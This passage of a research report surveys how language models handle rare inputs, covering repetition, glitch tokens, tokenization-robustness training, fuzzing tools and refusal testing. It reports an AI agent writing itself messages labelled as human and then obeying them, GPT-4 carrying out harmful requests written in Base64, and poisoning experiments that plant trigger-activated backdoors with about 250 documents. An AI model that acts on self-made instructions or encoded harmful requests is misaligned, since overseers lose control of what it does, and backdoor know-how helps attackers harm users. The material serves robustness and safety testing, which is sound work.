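It is uncertain whether the fault weakened the model's safeguards. One forum participant claimed that it did but gave no example. In Nicholls's responses, invented users sometimes asked for dangerous help, and Claude never agreed when it answered as itself. Some of the texts were still disturbing, including a scene in which a user describes an overdose.

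### Continuing a document or confusing the speakers?

Many users thought that Opus 5 had fallen back into the behaviour of a base model, which continues any text it is given. The blog's tests offer some support for this. When a message ended with an unfinished line in a document header, the response sometimes began with letters that turned the user's last word into a longer one. The model was evidently continuing the exact characters it had received.

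The rival explanation is that the model confuses the speakers' roles. In two of the blog's runs, Opus 5 wrote part of a document, then began to reason about it as if a user had sent it. One was an invented message about baking mooncakes for a grandmother, which the model then answered with advice on the dough. *Edward James Young's Shortform* (2026) reports a similar error from April. While Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code was monitoring training runs on its own, it wrote itself messages labelled as coming from a human, then followed them. Nothing prompted these messages, so a model can confuse the roles even when nobody has sent it an unfinished text.

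The two explanations overlap. A commenter on Young's post points out that a model given a conversation without its markers would process it as one undivided text and might well continue the user's side. Misreading the markers could therefore cause a chat model to behave like a base model.

Neither explanation is complete. When the blog's message broke off mid-word in an ordinary sentence, Opus 5 replied in all 12 runs that the message seemed to be cut off. A base model would have finished the word, as would a model that treated the user's turn as still open. Opus 5 continued the text only when a similar break came inside something that looked like a document.

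The difference between the training stages may explain this. Unfinished text is extremely common in pretraining, where predicting the next token always means continuing a text that has not ended. In post-training, most user messages are complete. Real users sometimes send half a sentence by accident, so the example conversations probably include a few cases where the assistant asks for the rest. They are less likely to include a lone dividing line, or an announcement with nothing after it, so the model has been trained much more to continue these inputs than to ask about them.

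This makes unfinished prompts a different problem from glitch tokens or long repetition, which the model cannot process properly. Opus 5 read the unfinished prompts without difficulty and responded with fluent text of the wrong kind. That would explain why a short description of the conversation was enough to stop the blog's version of the fault. Such a description did not always work for prompts that announced a text, since some users saw the fault in Claude's web interface, which has its own system prompt. An explicit announcement may be a stronger cue to continue than a dividing line.

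## How could the rare regions be listed systematically?

Researchers found many of these failures by accident. Rumbelow and Watkins came across glitch tokens while sorting embeddings, and engineers at Dropbox noticed the effect of repeated characters while checking their own products. A developer could search deliberately instead, because short scripts produce all these inputs and it is easy to put scripts in order of length. The search would have six steps:

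1. Write generators, which are short programs with a few parameters, such as "repeat token *t* *n* times".
2. Sort the generators by length and start with the shortest.
3. Try every value of the parameters if there are few enough, and a sample if there are not.
4. Search an open training corpus to check that the resulting text is rare.
5. Give the text to the model together with a task that has a known answer.
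6. Group the failures by what they have in common.

Nobody appears to have published a run of the whole procedure, but tools exist for most of the steps.

### Starting with the shortest programs

The list starts with the shortest programs because there are few of them and anyone can write them. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) explains that most strings have no program much shorter than themselves, because there are 2<sup>*n*</sup> strings of *n* bits but only 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1 shorter ones. The run of ten thousand apples has a program more than 20 bits shorter than itself, but by the same reasoning, fewer than one string in a million does.

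An easy way is to define a small language whose operations always finish, such as repeating a piece of text, joining two pieces or encoding one, and to list its programs by number of operations. One operation gives a repeated token or a sentence in Base64. Two operations give a repeated phrase, a run of copies followed by a question, or Base64 applied twice. Listing Python programs one character at a time would be wasteful, because nearly all short sequences of characters are invalid code, and some valid programs never finish, which no general method can always detect in advance. *The KoLMogorov Test* (2025) uses a small language to sample programs and their outputs automatically, though its purpose is to test whether models can find a short program for a given sequence.

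A developer who cannot run every program can draw them at random, with each extra bit of length halving a program's chance. A string *x* then comes up with probability

*P*(*x*) = Σ 2<sup>−*l*(*q*)</sup>

where the sum covers every program *q* that prints *x*, and *l*(*q*) is the program's length in bits. Nobody can compute this probability exactly, because that would require knowing which programs finish. Sampling from an approximation is simple, though: pick a random program and stop it after a time limit.

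### What full coverage costs

Suppose a developer repeats each of Qwen3.8-27B's 248,320 vocabulary entries 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 4,096 times. The twelve runs for one entry contain

2 + 4 + 8 + … + 4,096 = 8,190

tokens, so the whole vocabulary takes 248,320 × 8,190, or about 2 billion input tokens. With ordered pairs, there are far more phrases to repeat and each copy is two tokens long.

| What the script repeats | Number of phrases | Prompts | Input tokens |
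|---|---|---|---|
| Every single token | 248,320 | 3 million | 2 × 10<sup>9</sup> |
| Every ordered pair | 6.2 × 10<sup>10</sup> | 7.4 × 10<sup>11</sup> | 1.0 × 10<sup>15</sup> |
| Every ordered triple | 1.5 × 10<sup>16</sup> | 1.8 × 10<sup>17</sup> | 3.8 × 10<sup>20</sup> |

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) puts the full training data of the largest OLMo 2 chat model at 4.6 trillion tokens. Testing single tokens involves processing less than a two-thousandth of that number, and testing pairs involves processing more than 200 times that number.

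The developer can halve the computation by using one pass over the longest run to cover all twelve lengths. The model computes each position only from the ones before it, so the first 2,048 copies in a run of 4,096 produce the same internal values as a run of 2,048. The developer can save those values and ask the question separately after 2, 4, 8 copies and so on. The pairs would still take 5 × 10<sup>14</sup> tokens.

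A developer can therefore test every token individually, but can only sample combinations. Random sampling is good for estimating how common a fault is, but poor for ruling out rare ones. The same 2 billion tokens would be enough to test 124,160 randomly chosen pairs. If none of them failed, the usual 95 percent upper limit on the failure rate would be about 3 divided by the number of tests, or 0.0024 percent, which still allows for almost 1.5 million faulty pairs.

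The alternative is to narrow the list using some knowledge of what goes wrong. Jang and colleagues tested only pairs of incomplete tokens, which left at most 1.5 million candidates per vocabulary.

### Checking that the text is rare

In *Infini-gram*, Liu, Min and colleagues (2024) built a search engine on suffix arrays, the sorted lists that Nasr and colleagues used to recognize leaked text. It counts the occurrences of a string of any length in a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens in under 20 milliseconds on average. Indexing that corpus took about two days on one computer with 128 processor cores. According to infini-gram's *API Endpoint*, the public version now includes the full training data of several OLMo 2 models.

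If a run of 64 copies of a token never occurs in the corpus, longer runs of it can't either, so four well-chosen queries are enough to find the longest of the twelve runs that does occur. Covering the whole vocabulary takes about a million queries, or five and a half hours at 20 milliseconds each.

Two counts can also show how many separate runs there are, which the published counts of ten-token sequences cannot. Let *c*<sub>*n*</sub> be the number of places where *n* copies stand in a row. A run of length *L* contains *L* − *n* + 1 such places, and one fewer for *n* + 1 copies. The number of runs with at least *n* copies is therefore

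*c*<sub>*n*</sub> − *c*<sub>*n*+1</sub>

A single run of a hundred question marks contains 91 overlapping strings of ten question marks and 90 of eleven, so the difference between the two counts is 1. Repeating this subtraction for longer strings would show where repeated text goes from common to rare.

Infini-gram only finds matches that start and end at token boundaries, so a search for "a" counts the word, not the letter. This is a problem for odd encodings because the same characters can be split differently depending on their neighbours. *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem by indexing raw bytes. It also compresses the index to 44 percent of the size of the text, which makes searches slower. Counting a 1,000-character string takes 25 seconds in DCLM, the filtered dataset whose rules Dolma 3 adopted. Infini-gram mini's *API Endpoint* lists DCLM, the Pile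 and seven monthly web crawls from 2025, about 83 terabytes in all. If a family of inputs is common in the crawls but missing from DCLM, the filters probably removed it.

Sometimes the filter rules alone identify a rare region. *OLMoE* (2024), on another open model from the Allen Institute for AI, describes a filter that deletes every document in which a phrase of 1 to 13 tokens repeats 32 or more times in a row. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) explains that such repeats can cause sudden jumps in the model's error during training. OLMoE would be a good model to test because its pretraining text should contain no runs of 32 copies but may well contain runs of 31. If rarity alone caused failures, they should begin soon after that limit. In the models that Yona and colleagues tested, repeated tokens formed attention sinks only after 450 to 4,000 copies, which suggests that the point where failures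 begin differs from the filter's limit.

Finding no exact matches for a string can wrongly suggest that its type is rare, because new strings keep appearing even in a common format such as Base64. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found a related problem with OLMoTrace, which uses infini-gram to search a model's training data for exact matches with its output. When the names in a piece of code had changed, each new name broke the match, and for passages longer than 15 tokens OLMoTrace ranked the true source much worse than a method that compares overlapping fingerprints did. To measure how common a family of inputs is, a developer would do better to write a detector for it, such as a rule that recognizes Base64, and run it on a random sample of documents.

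Exact search is more reliable for the model's output. If a model diverges, a developer with the full training data can check whether the resulting text is copied from it. OLMoTrace is not ideal for this because it displays only the most distinctive matches and joins overlapping ones. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) points out that the full joined passage may never occur in the corpus. That paper's tool keeps every longest match separate.

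### Catalogues of known transformations

Existing test tools mostly contain lists of tricks that somebody has already described. For example, garak, a free scanner for language models, sends prompts from modules called probes and checks the answers with programs called detectors.

The scanner's standard repetition probe uses four common words. A longer version, off by default, uses 105 words and symbols, which is equal to 0.04 percent of the number of entries in Qwen3.8-27B's vocabulary. Another probe, based on the Dropbox work, runs three tests with 1,024 repeats each. It chooses its strings with the tokenizer of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so a string that is one token there may be several in the model under test. This matters because ChatGPT leaked text after one-token words but not after words of several tokens. The scanner also has a fixed list of suspected glitch tokens, and a faster version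 tries 100 of them. Scans of whole vocabularies have found tens of thousands of faulty entries in a single model.

Garak has 20 encoding schemes, including Base64, ROT13, Morse code, Braille and invisible characters, and 16 of them are on by default. The Quoted-Printable scheme leaves plain English unchanged, so it produces no rare input. The Morse and NATO-alphabet schemes drop characters they have no code for, so a model can decode the message perfectly and still not recover the original. Searching an open corpus would reveal the first problem, and decoding the message with a script would reveal the second.

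None of these probes systematically combines schemes. Twenty schemes give 400 ordered combinations of two, 8,000 of three and 160,000 of four. garak has components that encode, paraphrase or translate a prompt before sending it, so a user can build some combinations by hand.

Software testers have a standard way to avoid testing every combination of settings. They use a covering array, a small set of tests in which every pair of settings from different factors appears at least once. Suppose the factors are the encoding, the type of word, the number of copies, the position of the question, the language and the system prompt, with five settings each. There are 5<sup>6</sup> = 15,625 combinations, but 25 well-chosen tests cover every pair. The method relies on the assumption that most failures depend on only a few interacting factors, as *TestifAI* (2026) explains.

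For rare inputs, this assumption is partly right. ChatGPT's divergence depended mainly on the number of tokens in the word and the number of copies. But one-token words also differed greatly in how much text they yielded, and a covering array with five types of word would include very few individual words. The array's guarantee also depends on how the tester defines the factors, as *M³-Test* (2026) notes for tests that alter pictures and questions together. *M³-Test* compares reduced sets of tests with a complete library, and judges each set by both the combinations it contains and the failures it finds.

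### Fuzzing and neuron coverage

Fuzzing finds bugs in ordinary software by running a program on huge numbers of altered inputs. A coverage-guided fuzzer also records which parts of the code each input reaches. If an input reaches new code, the fuzzer keeps it and alters it further. *Semantic-Aware Fuzzing* (2025) measures coverage by the shares of functions, lines, regions and branches that have run. Coverage is useful because fuzzing can't reveal a bug until the faulty line runs.

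Code coverage does not carry over directly to neural networks. Most networks perform the same kinds of calculation on every input, so a single prompt can run nearly all the code. *DeepXplore* (2017) introduced neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons that at least one test input activates. It searched for inputs that raised this share and made similar networks disagree, and it found thousands of wrong answers in 15 networks. *TensorFuzz* (2018) compares each input's pattern of activations with earlier patterns, and treats the input as new if its pattern is far from all of them.

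In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) tested seven such measures on language models including BERT, T5 and Llama 2. Plain neuron coverage was nearly useless at low thresholds, because 5,000 ordinary examples already activated 96.6 percent of the neurons in Llama 2. A stricter measure, boundary coverage, counts neurons whose activation goes above or below its range on the training data. It rose when the researchers added inputs that the model got wrong, but it rose almost as much for harmless alterations, so it responds to new inputs whether or not the model fails on them. In models that generate text from left to right, the increase was 22.1 percentage points for errors and 21.6 for harmless alterations.

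Ren and colleagues also ran a fuzzer that altered 1,000 ordinary texts with synonyms, changes of tense and repetition. It produced 10,000 new inputs for each method:

| How the fuzzer chose which inputs to alter further | Inputs that changed the model's answer |
|---|---|
| At random | 1,589 |
| Neuron coverage | 1,604 |
| Boundary coverage | 1,815 |
| Boundary coverage, upper limit only | 1,801 |
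| All three together | 2,045 |

The combination found 29 percent more failures than random choice. It took about 265 seconds, but the paper gives no time for the random version, so random choice might find as many failures with the same computing time. The inputs were also small alterations of normal sentences, so the result is little evidence about inputs like ten thousand copies of a word.

Ren and colleagues average each neuron's value over all positions in the text, which should make long repetition easier to detect. An ordinary text has one enlarged vector, at the first token, while a long run of copies can have hundreds, so the average should move far outside its normal range. A measure that checked each position separately might miss the repetition, because the first token of every text already reaches those values.

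Another option is to count features instead of neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that rewrites a model's internal vector as a few active features from a long list, each ideally with one meaning. *Less is Enough* (2026) looks for features that a dataset never activates and creates new examples that activate them. But single features have the same problem as single neurons. In *Calibrating Lightweight Sparse Autoencoder Feature Steering* (2025), roughly ten thousand prompts activated over 99 percent of the features in the first layer of several models. Coverage was lower in deeper layers, partly because some features rarely activate. Counting combinations of features would avoid this problem, but there are too many combinations to cover, as with pairs of tokens.

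### Vector lengths and machine-written generators

For glitch tokens, signals inside the network work much better than general coverage. Land and Bartolo's ranking of vectors, for example, missed few severe cases. The unit of coverage here is the vocabulary entry, and the signal predicts failures because the same lack of training causes both the signal and the failures.

The signal has to suit the model, though. vauban's *Tokenizer Embedding Analysis*, a small project, tested the 2,000 entries with the shortest vectors and 2,000 random ones in two models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. The entries with short vectors failed no more often than the random ones, at 0.3 percent in both models against 0.3 and 0.6 percent. Each rate represents about a dozen tokens at most, so the comparison is weak. Small models also often share one table between input and output, which makes vector length the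 wrong signal. Ranking entries by vector length also would not flag the word "apple", whose vector is normal.

A developer could also ask a language model to invent new generators. Software testers already use language models in a similar way. In *Fuzzwise* (2025), GPT-4 writes starting inputs for a fuzzer, and a language model predicts which code those inputs will reach. *Semantic-Aware Fuzzing* warns that a model's suggestions can be repetitive, which limits how much code they reach. Both papers look for bugs in ordinary programs, so they don't show whether the approach finds failures in language models.

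Models learn mostly from text people wrote, so they will probably suggest tricks people have already described. Asking for programs that generate prompts, instead of finished prompts, should help somewhat, because a model can easily write a line of code that prints a word ten thousand times, even though it may be unable to write out all the copies itself. The developer can then search a corpus and discard any family that is common. The number of rare families that remain would be a sensible measure of coverage, though nobody seems to have tested whether more families lead to more failures.

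Failures on generated inputs are easier to group than failures on ordinary ones, because each generated input comes with its parameters. A developer might fit a simple statistical model and find that failures begin above 1,000 copies and only for one-token words. The developer can then reduce the number of copies to find the smallest input that still fails. For text without such parameters, *BehaviorBox* (2025) uses a sparse autoencoder to find narrow groups of words on which two models perform differently.

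### Tests that supply their own answers

Millions of tests are useful only if a program can mark them. A program can mark copying and counting tasks because the generator sets which word is repeated and how many times. It can also mark decoding tasks, and garak has a detector that compares the answer with the original text.

The choice of task still matters. Models often miscount long runs anyway, so a wrong count of 4,096 words is weak evidence about whether the model still follows its instructions. Asking the model to copy the run is more informative but requires as many output tokens as input tokens. A test that needs fewer output tokens puts an easy question with a short answer before the run and checks whether the model still answers it. Ordinary prose of the same length is a useful control that the Dropbox tests lacked.

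Open requests, such as "summarize this" or "give me advice", have no single right answer. One solution is metamorphic testing, which computer scientists proposed in 1998. The tester only needs to know how the output should change when the input changes, not what the correct output is. For example, if a harmless request gets a sensible answer in plain text, its encoded version should get an answer with the same meaning. *LLMORPH* (2026) describes a tool that applies such rules to unlabelled text.

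*From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026) reports about 560,000 tests of GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2 with 36 rules. On average, 18 percent of the tests broke a rule, but when people checked 937 of these cases, only about 62 percent were real failures. If that sample is typical, the real failure rate was about 11 percent. The false alarms came from changes that accidentally altered the meaning and from answers that differed but were both acceptable. With repeated words or Base64, the first kind should be less common because the script does not change the meaning, but the second kind would remain.

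Testing refusals also requires a judgement. garak's newer encoding probes check whether the model acts on an encoded instruction, which is harder to score than whether it decodes a sentence. Many developers would use another language model as the judge, but that model may have the same weakness. Showing the judge the plain request and the answer, without the rare text, is safer.

### Why the list is never complete

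There are infinitely many programs, so the list has no end. Its order also depends on the programming language. Python has Base64 and ROT13 in its standard library, but a Braille generator needs a table of characters, so it comes much later. The shortest programs for a string in two general-purpose languages differ in length by at most a constant, the length of a program that translates one language into the other. This difference matters little in theory, but the constant may be thousands of characters, while the generator for ten thousand apples has 14. With 95 printable characters, each extra character in a program can put 95 times as many programs ahead of it. Listing programs in several languages side by side would reduce the effect of any one choice.

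More computing power helps only to a limited extent. Testing every triple of tokens takes about 370,000 times as much computation as testing every pair. Computing power that doubled every year would take more than 18 years to grow that much, and triples are still very short. Longer prompts, more encodings and longer conversations each multiply the number of combinations further. The share of combinations that anyone has tested therefore shrinks towards zero as inputs get longer, even if the number of tests keeps growing.

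## Does synthetic training data teach a model to read rare inputs?

No list of rare inputs is complete, so training on generated examples is only worthwhile if the model also gets better at inputs the developer left out. This happens for text split into tokens in unusual ways, at least in small models. The gains for spelling errors are more uneven, and there is very little evidence about long repetition.

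### Random token splits

This work began in machine translation. In *Subword Regularization*, Kudo (2018) pointed out that a translation model treats different ways of splitting "Hello World" as completely different inputs. To address this, Kudo split each sentence at random every time the model trained on it.

The method gives each token a probability *p* and scores a split *x* by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens:

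*P*(*x*) = *p*(*x*<sub>1</sub>) *p*(*x*<sub>2</sub>) … *p*(*x*<sub>M</sub>)

It then draws one of the best-scoring splits, choosing split *i* with probability

*P*(*x*<sub>i</sub>)<sup>α</sup> / Σ<sub>j</sub> *P*(*x*<sub>j</sub>)<sup>α</sup>

The exponent α controls how much the splits vary. Suppose a word has two splits and one is nine times as probable as the other. The method picks the likelier one 90 percent of the time with α = 1, but only 55 percent of the time with α = 0.1.

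Kudo's method needs a different kind of tokenizer from byte-pair encoding. Provilkov, Emelianenko and Voita (2019), in *BPE-Dropout*, found a way to get random splits from byte-pair encoding itself. Their algorithm breaks a word into characters and then repeats three steps:

1. List every merge that the tokenizer's rules allow.
2. Remove each merge from the list with a fixed probability, usually 0.1.
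3. Carry out the highest-ranked merge that remains, or stop if none does.

For example, take a tokenizer with three merges, ranked in this order: t-h, a-t and th-at. It normally turns "that" into a single token. With a removal probability of 0.1, the results are:

| Tokens | Probability |
|---|---|
| that | 80.2% |
| th, a, t | 9.0% |
| th, at | 8.9% |
| t, h, a, t | 1.0% |
| t, h, at | 0.9% |

Once training is over, the model gets the normal splits again.

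Provilkov and colleagues then tested their models on misspelled text. They deleted, inserted or replaced one letter in about a tenth of the words, a kind of error neither model had trained on. In German-to-English translation, the misspellings lowered the ordinary model's score by 3.0 points on BLEU, a 100-point measure of similarity to human translations. The score of the model trained with BPE-dropout fell by 2.2 points. Across four tests, BPE-dropout reduced the loss in BLEU by between a quarter and just under half.

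BPE-dropout may also prevent some glitch tokens, because the model trains on fragments such as "rastructure". The embeddings of rare tokens were separate from the rest in the ordinary translation model, but not in the one trained with BPE-dropout. The method can't help with a leftover user name that never appears in the training text. GlitchPatch, the repair by Tang and colleagues, can fix such names without training.

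Developers seldom use BPE-dropout for large models, because the random tokenization slows training, according to *Exact Byte-Level Probabilities from Tokenized Language Models for FIM-Tasks and Model Ensembles* (2024).

### StochasTok and its successors

*StochasTok* (Sims, Foster and colleagues, 2025) does this with less computation. It tokenizes the text once in the normal way, then picks tokens at random and splits each into two smaller vocabulary entries that spell the same text. By default, it attempts one split for every ten tokens. The vocabulary stays the same, so a developer can switch the method on or off at any stage of training.

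The researchers pretrained 50-million-parameter models with and without these splits, then fine-tuned both with normal splits on questions such as which of four words contains the most n's. The StochasTok model became nearly perfect, while the ordinary one never reached high accuracy.

The improvement also extended beyond the training examples. Some questions asked which word contains, starts with or ends with a given piece, and in training that piece was never longer than half the answer. The StochasTok model did almost as well with longer pieces. In a separate test on adding long numbers, it was nearly perfect even when the numbers were split in three ways it had not trained on. A model trained only on numbers split into single digits got almost every answer wrong when they were split any other way.

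*Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* reports similar gains in a one-billion-parameter Llama model. The researchers fine-tuned it on the same kind of word questions, then tested it with normal splits and with splits drawn uniformly from all possible splits.

| Splits used in fine-tuning | Accuracy with normal splits | Change with random splits |
|---|---|---|
| Normal only | 94.0% | −29.8 points |
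| StochasTok, 0.1 extra splits per token | 94.8% | −11.7 points |
| StochasTok, 0.5 extra splits per token | 94.8% | −0.5 points |
| Drawn evenly, 1 extra split per token | 94.8% | +2.8 points |

Even ten worked examples in the prompt helped. When the examples were split into tokens in the usual way, randomly splitting the question lowered an 8-billion-parameter Llama's score from 83.9 to 70.3 percent. When StochasTok split the examples, the model scored 81.8 percent on the randomly split questions.

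Splits chosen to cause errors are much harder to defend against. A search for the worst split lowered the normally fine-tuned model from 94 to 6.1 percent, and a model trained on evenly drawn splits still fell to 69.6 percent. StochasTok misses some splits because it only splits one token into two at each step. It cannot turn "revolution" into "re", "vol" and "ution" if neither "revol" nor "volution" is in the vocabulary. Adding such splits to the training made models more resistant to the search, while drawing more evenly from the splits StochasTok could already produce made no significant difference. An attacker can apparently still exploit the kinds of split that training left out, even if the average score is good.

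These experiments used small models and questions about letters. Larger chat models may have less to gain, since Zheng and colleagues found that such models already tolerate many unusual splits. Ghosh and Jyothi note that most of this research centres on English, although unusual splits do more damage in many other languages.

### Spelling errors

Training with random splits probably helps with typos because changing one letter makes the tokenizer split the whole word differently. Dropping a word, by contrast, leaves the other tokens unchanged. Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026) compared the two in *When Is Noise Response Universal?* and found that, at equal rates, changing characters disturbed the token sequence 4 to 10 times as much as dropping words.

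They measured the effect on nine models that turn sentences into vectors so that a program can compare their meanings. If the share of damaged words or characters is ε, the fraction of the original score that remains is about

*e*<sup>−*k*ε</sup>

where *k* was about 1.5 for dropped words and between 5.7 and 8.7 for changed characters. At 10 percent damage, the models would therefore keep 86 percent of their score in the first case and 42 to 57 percent in the second. The comparison is a little unfair to typos, since changing a tenth of all characters damages about 41 percent of five-letter words.

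Training on noisy text raised accuracy on such text by up to 19 percent without hurting performance on clean text. Tao and colleagues describe this as robustness at a chosen scale of noise, so training on text with missing words may do little to help a model read typos.

Pretraining with random splits has mixed effects on unusual spelling. *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* compares two 50-million-parameter models on questions with many kinds of altered text, all tokenized normally. Random splits raised accuracy from 29 to 41 percent on keyboard errors and from 35 to 50 percent on historical spelling. But they lowered it from 59 to 41 percent on contractions and from 38 to 27 percent on abbreviations, and the overall score fell slightly, from 37.5 to 36.2 percent. Judging by the percentages, each category had only about 40 questions, so each of these category changes is a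 difference of four to seven answers.

An alternative is to build spelling into the model. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) points out that a model has to learn the spelling of "strawberry" several times, because capitals and leading spaces produce different tokens. It adds information about a token's letters to the embedding, with almost no extra computation. This improved results on spelling tasks and on standard benchmarks. It should also help with glitch tokens, since even an unused token's embedding would contain some information about its letters.

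### Long texts

A developer can expose a model to distant positions without using long texts. In 2023, Ruoss and colleagues proposed giving the tokens of a short training text random positions, in increasing order, from a much larger range. Five tokens might get the positions 3, 118, 119, 740 and 1,902 instead of 1 to 5. This trains the network on large distances with only the computation needed for a short text. Ruoss and colleagues tested the method on tasks based on formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by exact rules.

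Random positions address only one of the difficulties with long prompts. A five-token text still gives the model only five tokens to attend to, however far apart their positions are, so it doesn't train the model to find one relevant sentence among a million tokens of filler. That training requires texts that are actually long, which a script can make by hiding a fact in filler and adding a question about it. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect retrieval from prompts of almost a million tokens shows that training can largely solve this task, but it doesn't show how much synthetic text contributed.

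### Repetition

None of these experiments trained a model on long runs of one word, so the effect of such training can only be inferred. Newer Llama models handled more copies of a word before they stopped processing the input correctly, which is one reason to think such training might help. But the developers changed many things between versions, so the training data may not be the reason for the improvement.

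Yona and colleagues' theorem shows that, whatever the model's weights, the prompt loses all influence in an endless run of copies. Training could raise the number of copies a model can handle, perhaps far beyond what fits in its context window, but could not make that number infinite without a change in the model's design.

In a fairly simple controlled test, researchers could train two identical small models and give only one of them extra examples, each with a question, then up to 1,000 copies of a word, then the correct answer. They would keep some words out of these examples for testing. If the model had learned something general, it should also answer correctly when the question is followed by copies of one of those words, by a repeated two-word phrase, or by 4,000 copies of a word.

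### Training on random patterns

The broadest approach is to train on patterns from many random generators without choosing the kinds of pattern in advance. Guo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Pre-Pre-Training Improves Language Model Robustness to Noisy Pre-Training Data*, generated data with 1,000 small recurrent neural networks, which produce each token from the previous one and a running internal state. The networks had random, untrained weights, so their output looked like noise but followed hidden regularities. A language model trained on this output for 500 steps before training on any natural text.

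The researchers then replaced some of the natural training text with random tokens. With 15 percent noise, a billion-parameter model needed up to 49 percent fewer tokens of natural text to match the final result of a model that had skipped the first stage. The first stage took 65 million tokens, about a fiftieth the length of the main training.

The benefit depended heavily on the variety of the patterns. One or ten generators helped little, and the gains appeared at around 100. Starting with completely random tokens did not help. Sequences of matching brackets, the best source from earlier work, helped less than the recurrent networks did. Very complex generators also helped little, probably because the model could not learn their patterns.

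Guo and colleagues measured how well the models predicted clean text. Their result therefore shows that the first stage helps a model learn despite noise, but not that the finished model reads strange prompts better. During the noisy training, the models gradually attended less to links between corrupted tokens. This might also help with junk in a prompt, but that would need a separate test.

### When a prompt breaks the rules of the training text

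In *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models*, Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) tested how models respond to prompts that could never occur in their training data. They trained small models on artificial languages with two rules each. In one language, every string is some a's followed by the same number of b's. The prompt "bbaab" breaks the rule about order, but a model can still make the numbers equal by adding an "a".

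The table shows how often models followed the rule that was still possible. The transformer is the attention-based design behind most current language models, and the LSTM is an older recurrent design.

| Training language | Rule still possible | Chance | Transformer | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a's, then as many b's | Equal numbers | 15.4% | 65.7% | 37.6% |
| a's, then as many b's, then as many c's | Equal numbers | 0.3% | 18.7% | 6.8% |
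| Nested round and square brackets | Square brackets match | 12.7% | 98.0% | 54.3% |
| Starts with b, even number of a's | Even number | 50.0% | 44.5% | 86.2% |
| b's, then an even number of a's | Even number | 50.0% | 6.7% | 100% |

Transformers can therefore apply some of the rules they learned to a prompt that breaks the others. We can't infer much about unusual prompts from their failures in the last two rows, because they also did badly on normal prompts in those languages. The figures slightly overstate performance, since the researchers used each model's best accuracy.

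Two models can fit the training text equally well and still continue a prompt differently if that prompt has zero probability in the training data, because nothing in the text favours one continuation. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that an ideal model would follow the simplest rules consistent with its training. A real model's response depends on its design and the details of its training, unless somebody supplies examples.

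### How many examples does a rare region need?

The best evidence on how many examples a model needs to learn a rare input comes from research on data poisoning, in which an attacker plants documents in the training text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. In the planted documents, gibberish followed a rare trigger phrase.

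With 250 such documents, models of every size learned to write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. The attack failed with 100. The effect was no weaker in the largest models, though they trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016 percent of the 13-billion-parameter model's training tokens.

This suggests that covering a rare region may take little training text. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, so the same amount for each of 1,000 generators would total 420 million, or 0.007 percent of Olmo 3's main pretraining text. Covering every entry in Qwen3.8-27B's vocabulary this way would take about 104 billion tokens, or 2 percent of that text, but covering every ordered pair of entries would take more than 4,000 times as many tokens as the whole text contains.

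These estimates are probably optimistic, because linking one phrase to gibberish is much easier than learning to read an encoding. The learned response may also be narrow. In a second experiment, a trigger made a 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German, but similar-looking phrases did not. Such precision helps an attacker, but it is a problem for a developer who wants a few examples to cover a whole family of inputs. Guo and colleagues' results with different numbers of generators also suggest that the variety of examples matters as much as the quantity.

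The poisoning result also means that whoever supplies the only examples of a rare input can decide how the model responds to it. If the developer supplies none, a few hundred web pages from someone else may be enough. Filters offer some protection, since a rule that deletes long repetition also deletes an attacker's repetitive pages. But a short trigger phrase in an otherwise normal document can get past such a rule.

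A developer's own examples might prevent this by showing the model correct responses. Souly and colleagues didn't test that defence, but they found that further training on clean text slowly weakened the German response. The effect of useful synthetic examples could fade in the same way, so developers should probably spread them through training. In the German experiment, the model also needed more examples to learn the response when many of them were in the same training step.

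### What it costs

The amount of extra computation depends on the method. BPE-dropout made sentences about 25 percent longer. With 4 million English–French sentence pairs, it also increased the translation model's training from 100,000 steps to 321,000 when only the source text was split randomly, but with 16 million pairs it added no steps. StochasTok's default setting lengthens the text by at most 10 percent.

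Training with extra splits can also make a model worse on ordinary text. Sims and colleagues found no loss on standard benchmarks with 0.1 extra splits per token. *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* reports that with 0.5, perplexity on normally split text rose from 29.8 to 53.1, and accuracy on a set of school science questions fell from 37.8 to 33.0 percent. Part of the rise in perplexity is harmless, because the model now spreads probability over several ways of splitting the same word.

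A more serious risk is that the model learns to produce the junk as well as read it. In pretraining, a model learns to predict every token in a document, including the ten-thousandth "apple". The poisoning experiments show that a few hundred documents can make a model write gibberish, and the toy navigation experiment shows that a small share of looping examples can make loops persist.

The usual solution is to put the rare form only in the input. Provilkov and colleagues found that, with 16 million sentence pairs, random splits in the source text raised the translation score from 34.4 to 34.8, while random splits in both the source and target text lowered it to 33.7. A developer can show a chat model ten thousand copies of a word and calculate the training error only on the answer that follows. This doesn't fully work for glitch tokens, because a model that has to repeat a rare name must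 also learn to write it.

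## Does safety training carry over to rare forms of a request?

A model that learns to read a rare form of text can also carry out harmful requests written in it, as GPT-4 did with Base64, so the model has to get better at refusing such requests as it gets better at reading them. Developers can test for this by training the model to refuse some kinds of altered requests and then trying kinds they left out of the training.

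For each left-out family, the test should measure the share of harmful requests that the model answers and the share of harmless requests in the same form that it refuses. Without the second measurement, a model that refuses everything written in Morse code would look perfectly safe. The test should also check whether the model understands the requests, as Maddula's did. *Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025) found that models often failed to refuse requests in ciphers or in languages with little training text but gave poor answers, so counting refusals alone overstated the harm.

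### Training the model itself

To train refusals on synthetic variants, a developer starts with harmful requests in plain text and uses a script or another model to rewrite each one in several forms. The developer then pairs every version with a refusal. The training data should also include harmless requests in the same forms, paired with helpful answers. Otherwise the model can do well in training by refusing every request written in those forms.

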